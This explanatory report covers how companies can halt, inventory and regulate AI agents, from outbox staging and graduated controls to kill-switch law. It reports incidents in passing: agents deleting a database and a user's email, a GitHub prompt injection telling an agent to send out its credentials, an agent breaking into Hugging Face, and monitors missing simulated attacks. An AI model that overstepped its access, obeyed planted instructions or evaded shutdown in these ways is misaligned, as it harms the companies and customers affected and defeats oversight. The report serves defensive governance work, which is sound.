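An email is easier to stop before it leaves than to correct afterwards. Staging holds an agent's outside actions in a queue, called an outbox, until a check is complete. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole task. The agent changes a temporary copy of its files, and its messages wait in the outbox. The system then examines the task as a whole and either releases all the changes and messages or discards them all.

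Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one of their examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues that could leak the key. A gate that checks one action at a time, as Khan's does, could miss that risk.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a policy violation. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Stand-ins for existing defences caught 14 in time, and Cordon caught all 45. Because the researchers built the stand-ins themselves, the comparison is better evidence for the value of checking a whole task than for how well commercial products perform.

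Staging also makes a sudden stop safer, because an operator can discard whatever is still in the outbox. But some actions can't wait there. The shop's agent must check whether a card payment succeeded before it records the order, so it can't leave the charge until the end. The shop can partly solve this by placing a temporary hold on the money, which it can release without a refund, and collecting the payment once the order is recorded.

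An agent working on somebody else's website may have no outbox. Shah and Kathrotia note that submitted forms on live sites cannot be rolled back, so some systems predict the result of an action before taking it. The gym agent instead tested the cancellation command on a real customer. It later promised to use a "dry-run approach", but without a practice mode in the booking software, it could only have predicted what the command would do.

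### When stopping the agent causes an incident

Stopping an agent can also do harm by interrupting work that people depend on. Sultan Meghji told American Banker that if a bank takes an AI system offline in the middle of payments, fraud screening or collections without a fallback, that is "its own operational incident". Meghji runs the technology consultancy Frontier Foundry and was formerly chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

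Suddenly halting an agent that screens payments for fraud can do damage. Suppose the agent checks 12,000 payments an hour, of which 12 are fraudulent. If the bank halts it, the bank can either let payments through unchecked and miss 12 frauds an hour, or hold all 12,000 and delay 11,988 legitimate payments. A simpler set of rules, ready to take over, would avoid both extremes. Halting the shop's refund agent is much less serious because complaints can wait until staff reach them.

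Meghji recommends graduated controls: throttle the system, constrain it, put a person in the loop, and only then stop it completely. For the refund agent, this could mean:

1. Slow it from 60 writes a minute to six.
2. Narrow its permissions, for example by lowering its refund limit from €100 to €20.
3. Require a person to approve every refund.
4. Halt it and pass new complaints to staff.

Slowing the agent gives people time to work out what is wrong. If that takes ten minutes, the agent makes 60 writes instead of 600, and customers with genuine complaints still get an answer.

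A company can apply the same idea to individual actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, modify it, defer it until some condition is met, roll it back, or narrow the agent's permissions. For instance, the software could cut a €400 refund to the €40 the customer paid and let the agent continue. In Tallam's tests, the core program made such decisions in a few millionths of a second, but Tallam did not test the full design with a live agent.

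People are much slower, which is the main objection to graduated controls. An operator has to judge which level is right, and a fast failure may not leave time for that. Meghji himself warned that an agent could take a bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds. At that rate, an operator who spent one minute deciding between throttling and stopping would allow 3,000 more actions.

He also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which in August 2012 accidentally reactivated an old program that made millions of mistaken trades. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. At that average rate, if staff had spent five minutes trying gentler measures that didn't work, the firm would have lost about another $49 million.

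The objection is strongest against a procedure that requires people to work through the levels in order, but software can apply the first levels automatically. If the shop's agent normally issues 20 refunds a minute, the payment system could hold any refunds beyond 30 a minute for approval and alert a manager. The old Knight program had no such limit. A false alarm would delay some refunds on a busy day, whereas an automatic halt would delay them all, so the shop can make this limit more sensitive than the trigger for a halt.

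Automatic limits work only if someone has defined abnormal behaviour, which Meghji says most institutions using AI have not done. The limits also do not stop a single catastrophic action within the normal rate, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

The company can choose the starting level for each agent by comparing the damage from another minute of operation with the damage from a minute offline. A trading program that is losing millions should stop at once, even if that leaves some trades half finished. A fraud-screening agent that wrongly rejects a few payments should probably keep running under supervision while staff prepare the fallback.

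Meghji's worst case is a slow failure, with a model making thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. Once someone notices, the company has plenty of time to use graduated controls, but by then it may have hundreds of thousands of decisions to review. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. With those links, if the shop found a wrong price in its catalogue, it could list the customers the agent had overcharged and refund them. Few systems are ready for this kind of repair, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back changes.

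## The company that found 18,000 agents, and the case for listing those that can write

A company can't throttle an agent or repair its mistakes unless it knows the agent exists. In August 2026, a Fortune 500 company switched on a tool that looks for AI agents and found 18,000 on its computers, though it had approved only 300. Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike, opened a conference talk with those numbers the next month, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026).

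Sentonas was launching Falcon Guardian, a product that finds and controls agents, so he had an incentive to pick a striking case. The figures come from CrowdStrike alone, and Columbus does not name the customer.

### How the search worked and what it counted

CrowdStrike's customers already run its sensor, a small program that watches for attacks, on their laptops, desktops and servers. CrowdStrike says the sensor records the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of the applications on each machine. Guardian uses the same sensor to look for agents. CrowdStrike (2026) says Guardian shows where each agent runs, who uses it and its security status. For the agents it supports, Guardian also links a user's prompt and the agent's tool calls to what then happened on the machine.

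All 18,000 agents appeared on the first day. The customer did not have to install anything new, so the agents had built up over months rather than spreading suddenly in August.

The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which are coding agents that engineers can often install without asking anyone. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the 17,700 unapproved agents were shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without the company's knowledge or permission. Some may have been copies of tools that the company allowed but had never registered individually.

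The 18,000 and the 300 may not count the same thing. In its launch announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) does not define an agent or say whether three coding tools on one laptop count once or three times. If each installation counts, 6,000 engineers with three tools apiece would account for all 18,000, while the 300 might be approved products or projects. The choice of unit can change the count greatly. Across all its customers, CrowdStrike had earlier counted about 1,800 AI applications but nearly 160 million copies of them, or roughly 89,000 per application.

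These counts can be loose. CrowdStrike also puts the number of agents at about 90 per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far fewer than a typical Fortune 500 firm. Either the two figures use different definitions, or the customer must have far fewer agents per employee than average.

It is also unclear how many of the 18,000 were in use. Columbus describes them as active, but the inventory described in CrowdStrike's announcement covers "every running and dormant agent".

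None of this gives the number of agents that could change the company's systems. A coding agent can edit files, but if it can reach only an engineer's own copy of the code, a mistake may take an afternoon to fix. The same program on another engineer's computer might have the password to the live database. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told Columbus that agents are "using the user's identity", so two identical copies can have very different powers. The shop's refund agent might run entirely in a software supplier's cloud, where a search of the shop's own computers would never find it.

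### Idle agents that keep their access

Arrakis Security, a company that sells protection for agents, examined permissions more directly by analyzing thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections.

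A dormant agent has no running program to stop, but it can start again. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that worked from outside the organisation. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and an unsigned one does not check who sent the request. At the same rates, a company with 1,000 agents would have about 760 dormant ones, and an outsider who learned their webhook addresses could start around 190 of them. Each would act with whatever access it had when people last used it.

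Arrakis also found that 22.9% of all the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, and that 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's own configuration. Deleting an employee's account would not remove such a key.

The 76% may overstate how many agents have been forgotten. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 90 days, so it can look dormant after 60 even if someone still maintains it. The 44% is a safer estimate, although it would still include a job that runs once a year. The title of the press release *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (Hackread, 2026) applies the 76% to AI agents in general, but the sample came from one vendor's customers.

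Arrakis also found that 70% of the agents examined had a connection it classed as sensitive, and that 99.4% of those had no verified protection against data loss on it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Arrakis counted connections to AI model services as sensitive, and an agent can hardly work without a model.

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, blames missing owners: "When an agent stops being used, nobody removes anything." That fits the survey finding that few organisations have a defined owner for most of their agents. It also suggests that the easiest improvement for many companies is to find the agents nobody uses and delete their keys.

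### The argument for starting with agents that can write

Andrew Obadiaru, the chief information security officer at Cobalt, a company that tests other firms' defences, told Columbus that the first step is "to know what you have". The next is to match each agent to its effective permissions, which are the things it can really do, whatever somebody meant to allow. A company with 18,000 agents can't do this for all of them at once. The case for beginning with the agents that can write runs as follows:

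1. A company cannot revoke an agent's access, narrow it or give the agent an owner until it has identified the agent.
2. Most actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and sent messages, require write access.
3. Only some agents can write to the company's shared systems, so a list of them is short enough to finish.
4. The list therefore costs little, and the company should make it early because later controls depend on it.

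The first step is true of controls aimed at a particular agent, but other controls work on agents that nobody has listed. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects a volume from every program that calls Railway's API, and a refund limit in the payment system applies to unknown agents as well as known ones. A company has no reason to postpone such limits until its list is complete.

The third step depends on which agents the company counts as able to write. Nearly every coding agent can write to files, so a list of everything that can write might include most of the 18,000. At 15 minutes an entry, listing all 18,000 would take 4,500 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The company could instead write one entry for each standard installation that can change only local files, and individual entries for agents that can change shared systems. If that came to 240 entries, they would take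 60 hours. The 240 is illustrative, because CrowdStrike has not published how many of the agents could write to local files or shared systems.

Listing agents as a group can hide one that has more access than the others. PocketOS's agent would have looked like an ordinary coding tool until it found the Railway token. A group entry is safe only if somebody has also searched the machines those agents run on for stray access keys.

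The clearest benefit of listing an agent comes during an incident. Suppose the refund agent goes wrong at its usual 60 writes a minute, and the employee who notices needs 20 minutes to find out who runs it and how to stop it. The agent makes 1,200 writes in that time. If the list has an entry that the employee can find and follow in two minutes, the agent makes 120.

An entry could have helped PocketOS only before the deletion, and only if somebody had tested the token. PocketOS believed that the token managed web domains, so an entry based on that belief would have contained the same mistake.

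### What an entry should contain

The table shows a possible entry for the shop's refund agent.

| Field | What to record | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person and a deputy | The head of customer service; the evening shift manager |
| Identity | The account it acts under, and who else uses that account | Its own account, shared with nobody |
| Credentials | Where each one is, when it expires and what it allows when tested | A five-minute payment token; a database login; a mail login |
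| Systems and operations | Each change it can make | Refund up to €100; edit one field of a customer's record; email the customer who complained |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can undo each change | Record: yes. Refund: only if the customer returns the money. Email: no, but staff can send a correction |
| Other agents | Whether it can create sub-agents or give work to other agents | It can start one to draft emails, without access to payments |
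| Starting | What can start it, and when it last ran | A new complaint; today |
| Stopping | The steps, and who may take them | Press the stop button, then block the payment account; any shift manager |
| Last stop test | The date and the result | 12 November; the last write landed 40 seconds after the order |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, because departments disagree about who is responsible for agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 28% of respondents said security leads on agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Only 9% named the team that normally manages identity and access. CrowdStrike's inventory records who deployed each agent, which can help identify an owner, but that person may have since changed jobs.

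The entry has to cover the other agents that an agent can pass tasks to, because its own permissions may not show everything it can cause to happen. Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to another agent with separate credentials, and so get a result they had no permission to produce themselves. If the refund agent could ask an accounts agent to pay an invoice, a list of the refund agent's tokens would not show that.

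Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. The inventory's owner and operations fields help with the first two. Contesting an action also requires a log of what the agent did, which the inventory can link to but not replace.

### Ranking four agents

Once a company has listed its agents, it has to decide which to deal with first. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes a study that scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on attack surface (the ways in), blast radius (the damage a takeover could do) and defence controls. The study found that a single hostile document could take over nearly all of them.

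The shop can use the same three measures for its own agents. In this example, it scores each measure from 1 to 3, where 3 is worst, and multiplies the three scores.

| Agent | Situation | Ways in | Damage | Weakness of controls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Reads public web pages; its laptop holds a token for the whole hosting account; nobody has tested a stop | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
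| Old discount agent | Last ran seven months ago; can email every customer; starts from an unsigned webhook; its owner has left | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Refund agent | Reads complaints from strangers; has a €100 limit and a tested stop | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Sales report agent | Reads the order database and fills in an internal chart | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are judgements, and multiplying them is only a convention. Adding them gives the same order here: 9, 8, 6 and 4. If the two methods gave different orders, the shop would have to look more closely at the agents that changed places.

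The refund agent ranks third even though it moves money all day, because the shop has limited what it can do and knows how to stop it. The idle discount agent ranks second, but it is the easiest to fix, so the shop might reasonably deal with it first. Deleting its key and webhook takes minutes and disrupts nobody. The coding agent takes more work. If an engineer replaces its token with one that reaches only the staging environment, its damage score falls to 1 and its total to 9.

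A search of the shop's laptops would probably have found only the coding agent. The other three could all run on a supplier's servers.

### Where to look for agents

No single source covers everything, so companies have to combine several.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Agents with their own accounts, and the applications those accounts can open | Products with separate logins; agents that use a person's login |
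| Token grants | Outside applications that staff have connected to email, files or other services, and the access they approved | Keys that somebody created elsewhere and pasted into a configuration |
| Device scans | Agents installed on managed computers, and who uses them | Agents in suppliers' clouds or on personal computers; what a credential allows in another system |
| Network logs | Traffic to model providers and other services | Traffic between two outside services; what the agent did on the device |
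| Agent registries from large vendors | Agents built on or registered with that vendor's platform | Agents built elsewhere that nobody registered |

The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 third-party products with embedded AI sat outside single sign-on (one company login for many applications) in the environments studied. A company may have bought such a product years ago and acquired the agent later in a software update. Agents that use a person's login are also hard to spot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

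NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* compares the vendors and finds that each has the best visibility where its software already runs. Palo Alto Networks monitors network and cloud traffic, which covers more than a device sensor but doesn't show what an agent did on a laptop. Microsoft's tools work closely with its own identity system and are less useful for agents from other companies. NAND Research considers CrowdStrike's device-based monitoring sound but warns that customers will depend on one supplier for more of their security. NAND Research works with many technology companies, possibly including some of these vendors.

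Companies that buy such products still have a problem with agents in the cloud, which a scan of employees' devices does nothing to solve. Riley (2026) described this problem in November in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*.

Vendor registries should help as more companies build agents on the large cloud platforms. CrowdStrike's software, for example, now connects to Google Cloud's Agent Registry, according to *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026). A company that uses three such platforms will still have to reconcile three registries.

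The same agent can also appear in several sources. The refund agent might appear as an account in the identity provider, a token at the payment company and an entry in a registry. Adding the sources together would count it three times, so somebody has to match the records, usually through the credential they share.

A shorter way to start a list of agents that can write is to take the company's ten most important systems, list every account and key that can make changes to them, and find out what uses each one. PocketOS would have found its Railway token this way, whether or not an agent had found it yet. This method would miss agents that work through employees' logins, so the company would also have to ask the people with the broadest permissions which agents they run.

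### When the list falls out of date

Danny Brickman, the chief executive of Oasis Security, warns that new agents "can mint credentials and permissions in minutes" while many companies still keep track with spreadsheets. The Cloud Security Alliance quotes him in its announcement of a survey that Oasis paid for. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar warning that machine identities are outgrowing the systems meant to track them.

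The objection is right about lists that people update once a year. Suppose a company lists all 200 of its agents that can write, then adds five a week and retires none. A year later it has 460, and the list covers 43% of them. CrowdStrike uses software to update the inventory continuously, as a company speaker explains in Channel Insider's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Secures Autonomous AI Agents*. That helps with agents the sensor can detect, but it can't fill in an agent's owner or determine whether a refund is reversible.

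A better reply is to require registration before an agent receives credentials. The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise refusing access to unregistered agents. When a developer requests a payment token for a new agent, the issuing service first looks for an entry with an owner, a list of operations and a tested way to stop the agent. It issues tokens only if it finds such an entry. The tokens are short-lived and cover only the listed operations, and the service keeps renewing them for as long as the registration is current.

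Registration might expire after 90 days unless the owner confirms that the agent is still needed. An abandoned agent would then lose its access within three months even if everyone had forgotten about it, but a quarterly reporting agent would keep its access because its owner would renew the registration.

The rule covers only credentials that the company issues, not an employee's own login or keys that an outside company such as Railway gives to anyone with an account. The company also has to replace the permanent keys already in use, or the agents that hold them will never need to register.

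Automating the inventory can also defeat its purpose. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, Guardian found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's new identity provider, with no person involved. This keeps the inventory current, but if an agent gets an approved identity just by being found, nobody has decided whether it should have one. A safer design would record the agent automatically but withhold any write credential until a person accepts ownership of the agent.

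### When an agent gains a new tool

An accurate entry can become wrong without anyone issuing a new credential. Surapani and colleagues note that agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work. In another CrowdStrike demonstration, Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository, which would have made a previously correct entry for the agent wrong. The plugin set up a local MCP server that stole credentials every time the agent called a tool. CrowdStrike said its sensor caught the theft.

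An entry stays accurate longer if it records what the agent's credentials allow, because a new tool cannot write to a database through a read-only login. The entry can still become outdated if a new tool comes with its own credential, or if the agent can use a powerful credential already stored on the machine. The company can require the agent to be registered again whenever it gets a new credential, and can run the agent where it cannot read other programs' keys.

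CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, proposes a limit that does not depend on tools. An agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it", he said at the conference. This would stop an agent from gaining powers its user lacks, but a senior engineer's agent could still delete a lot.

### Agents that can only read

The second step of the argument is that most irreversible actions need write access. Disclosure is the large exception. The sales report agent in the example can read every customer's address, so it could disclose them even though it cannot change an order.

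To leak the addresses, the agent needs a way to send them out. Sending email counts as a write, so an agent that can do it would already be on the list. Other routes are less obvious. For example, an agent that can open web pages might have only "read" tools, but it can put a customer's address in the URL it requests, and the site's owner will receive it.

A company can list every agent that can change something or send information outside. Agents that can delete data or make payments would come first, followed by those that can read sensitive data and send it out. This list is longer than one limited to agents with write access, possibly much longer, which weakens the claim that compiling it is a small job. It is still shorter than a list of every agent, because an agent that only reads data for an internal chart would stay off it.

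### When a list becomes a control

Kurtz makes the last objection in CrowdStrike's announcement: "Governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion." Listing the refund agent, for example, does not stop it from issuing refunds.

CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian lets administrators list the agents allowed on company machines and blocks the rest, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). CrowdStrike's own post specifies that the limit applies to types of agent, so a company that approved Cursor would also approve a copy of Cursor with access to a token like PocketOS's. To limit what that copy can do, the company has to enforce the permissions in each list entry through the agent's credentials and in the systems that accept them.

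Switching on such a barrier all at once would also be risky. The Fortune 500 customer would have cut off up to 17,700 agents, some of which employees presumably relied on, and a few employees might have moved theirs to personal computers that no sensor covers. Giving staff a few weeks to register their agents before blocking starts would disrupt less work and produce a better list.

In a July survey of 116 enterprises by VentureBeat, which published Columbus's report, 18% isolated their highest-risk agents and only 8% combined isolation with enforcement. A company has to know which agents are highest-risk before it can isolate them.

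A list also lets staff stop the right agents. In a third CrowdStrike demonstration, a coding agent read a discussion on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The discussion contained a hidden instruction to load a malicious skill (a packaged set of instructions) and send out the agent's cloud credentials. The sensor blocked the attempt, and a search of the records then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. Staff could stop those 12 and leave the rest working. Without such records, they would have to halt every coding agent in the company or leave some of the compromised ones running.

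## What laws and international guidance say about stopping agents

A company that has listed its agents is still mostly free to decide how well it can stop them. The Five Eyes guidance and the most detailed international statement on the subject are both only advice. The European Union has a binding rule, but it covers only some agents and does not apply until December 2027. A bill in the US Congress would cover the largest AI suppliers, and Australia has set requirements for its own government agencies.

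### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers, officials and AI companies met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included Summer Yue, whose agent had deleted her email in February.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The eighth is interruptibility. It requires that people be able to pause an agent, redirect it, stop it and undo what it has done "at any point", using controls that the agent has no way to interfere with. Bengio and colleagues divide the work among three parties:

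- **Developers** build shutdown and override controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning. They also provide ways to redirect an agent without ending its whole task, and to respond in steps, from slowing it down to shutting it off.
- **Deployers**, the organisations that put the agent to work, decide how serious a problem has to be before somebody intervenes.
- **Whoever controls the execution environment** reverses the agent's effects on it when necessary. This may be the deployer, the company that provides the platform, or both.

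For the shop's refund agent, the software's developer would build the stop button and the shop would decide when to press it. The shop would also correct any wrong customer records, because it controls the database. Responsibility for the mistaken kettle order is less clear. The supplier's system accepted the order, but the supplier is neither the deployer nor the platform provider, so the principle gives it no duty to take the order back.

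Organisations also cannot fully meet the definition once an agent has acted, because some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. They can meet it for these actions only by holding each one until somebody has checked it.

Some governments have taken similar positions. According to Bengio and colleagues, a Chinese safety framework calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority studied OpenClaw, the agent Yue used, and recommended running kill switches separately from the agent so that it cannot interfere with them.

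The Consensus is a scientific document and is not binding. It also leaves the safe retirement of agents to future work, including how to revoke their credentials and end their sub-agents and background tasks.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Each ability is required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not define a safe state.

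Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on how much it can change. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that rejects job applicants or assesses people for loans would probably count as high-risk. The shop's refund agent, the Five Eyes procurement agent and PocketOS's coding agent probably would not, although each can do serious damage. Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company's lost database does not usually threaten.

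The Act can exempt a system in one of these fields from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify such cases, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 June.

A company probably can't escape the rule by dividing the work among several agents. According to *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, the draft guidelines treat linked agents together if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent reads CVs, a second ranks them and a third sends rejections, the three would count as one high-risk system.

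Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* explains that a company can also become a provider, without building anything, by repurposing a general AI system for a use in Annex III. If an HR department tells its AI office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer may become responsible for giving the assistant a proper stop control.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

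Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. An employer that starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14 if the agent's design doesn't change significantly. Agents seldom stay the same for long, but it is unclear whether replacing the model or adding a tool would be a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

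### The US kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an organisation that meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
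- It makes that technology available to others, for example through a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to review these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the limits could change.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

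After an incident, DHS could order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and DHS would verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records.

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines could equal a full year's revenue from the technology for a company that earned just enough to be covered.

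The bill would not apply to most companies' own use of agents. The shop only uses a model, so the bill would not require it to be able to stop its refund agent. Besides developers, the bill could cover a large software company that sold agents built on another company's model, if it earned enough from them. The sponsors' description in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, might suggest that only developers are covered.

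A shutdown could still affect the shop. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown order could interrupt businesses that depend on the model. An agent that lost its model between charging a customer and recording the order would leave a charge with no recorded order, just as if the shop had stopped the agent at that point. The supplier would have to notify users as far as practicable, but not necessarily before the shutdown. The bill would also have DHS consider requiring gentler measures, including a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

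The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only technology that a company offers to others. DHS could argue that the incident stopped being a test once the agent reached another company's systems, but the model would still have been unreleased.

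In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress does not, the bill will lapse and somebody will have to introduce it again.

### Australia's requirements for its own agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for the federal government, published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard on 4 June. The agency wants authorised staff to be able to watch an agent in real time, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it.

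Government agencies must keep agents under human oversight. Either a person approves actions before they happen, or the agent works by itself while people watch and step in when needed. Under this requirement, the Digital Transformation Agency lists "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions".

The line on irreversible actions appears in the explanatory notes of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Technical standard for government's use of artificial intelligence*, which are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. An agency must have effective human oversight. It could apparently provide this by having someone watch an agent make irreversible changes instead of approving each one, although someone watching PocketOS's agent would have had nine seconds to stop it.

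The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* also requires fail-safes. The notes on this requirement mention automatic rollbacks and minimum technical requirements for kill switches, but leave each agency to set those minimums. The Digital Transformation Agency describes the addendum as "best practice guidance" that agencies are expected to apply, even though its requirements use the word "must".

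### One late action under all four texts

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants. At 16:50 the agent passes 40 rejection emails to a separate mail program, which will send them at 17:00. At 16:55 a manager realises that the agent has misread the job requirements and presses stop. The agent halts at once, but the mail program still sends all 40 emails.

| Text | Could the organisation comply and still send the emails? | Why |
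|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Not under the definition, but it binds nobody | People must be able to stop the agent's actions "at any point", which should include queued emails |
| Article 14 | Probably | The system came to a halt, and the mail program may not be part of it |
| US bill | Yes | The model's supplier has to stop the model, and the mail program doesn't need it |
| Australian requirements | Probably | The agency had human oversight and a kill switch, and no requirement mentions work already sent |

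Whether Article 14 requires a stop button to halt actions already queued depends on what counts as a safe state. A regulator could argue that a recruitment system is not in a safe state while its wrongful rejections are waiting to go out, so the stop button must also clear the mail queue. An employer could reply that Article 14 concerns the AI system and that the mail program is ordinary software. The technical standards could settle this, so the delay may be useful if their writers address work that has left the AI system but not yet taken effect.

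The addendum from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is also open to interpretation. Its introduction presents kill switches and rollback as ways to halt an agent and "restore the last known safe state", but its shutdown requirement covers an agent's processes, memory, tools and logs, and does not mention messages that the agent has already handed to another program.

### Binding rules and nominal switches

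The argument for binding rules is that advice has not been enough. Few organisations in ISACA's poll regularly tested a documented shutdown process. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. A company may also underinvest in stopping its agents because other people bear much of the harm. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, much of the harm fell on the car rental firms.

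Supporters of the US bill also say that reliable shutdown controls would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues in the statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build these controls, though the surveys suggest that many have not acted on it.

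The argument against requiring a switch is that the rule would reward companies for having one even if it stopped little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that advanced AI runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Companies combine monitoring with ways to halt agents and cut off their resources. The software company MuleSoft, for instance, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request or a whole account and block the agent's credentials. Buying it might satisfy an inspector, but neither halting the agent nor blocking its credentials would have recalled the 40 emails. A company that also traced its agents' queued work would have spent more and received no extra credit under the rule.

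A switch also doesn't help until somebody notices a fault. Axios reports on tests described in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. It missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor systems, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires continuous monitoring of agents. The US bill doesn't require monitoring, and its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of an incident.

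Mandatory approvals can also become a formality. Bengio and colleagues note that Perplexity and Anthropic have warned about approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them. An organisation could then prove that a person had approved every action, even though nobody had really considered any of them.

These objections are stronger against rules that prescribe a particular control than against binding rules in general. A law could instead require organisations to produce evidence of results by regularly stopping an agent in the middle of realistic work, recording when its last change took effect, and listing anything still waiting in other systems. The US bill would do part of this by having DHS verify that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, but DHS would check only the model, not the work it had already started.

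Such a law could not require that nothing happen after a stop, because many outside services cannot confirm what they are still holding. It could accept "unknown" as an answer, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does, as long as the organisation named the system and followed up. The employer's first test would then have revealed the mail queue, and the manager who pressed stop at 16:55 would have had five minutes to empty it.
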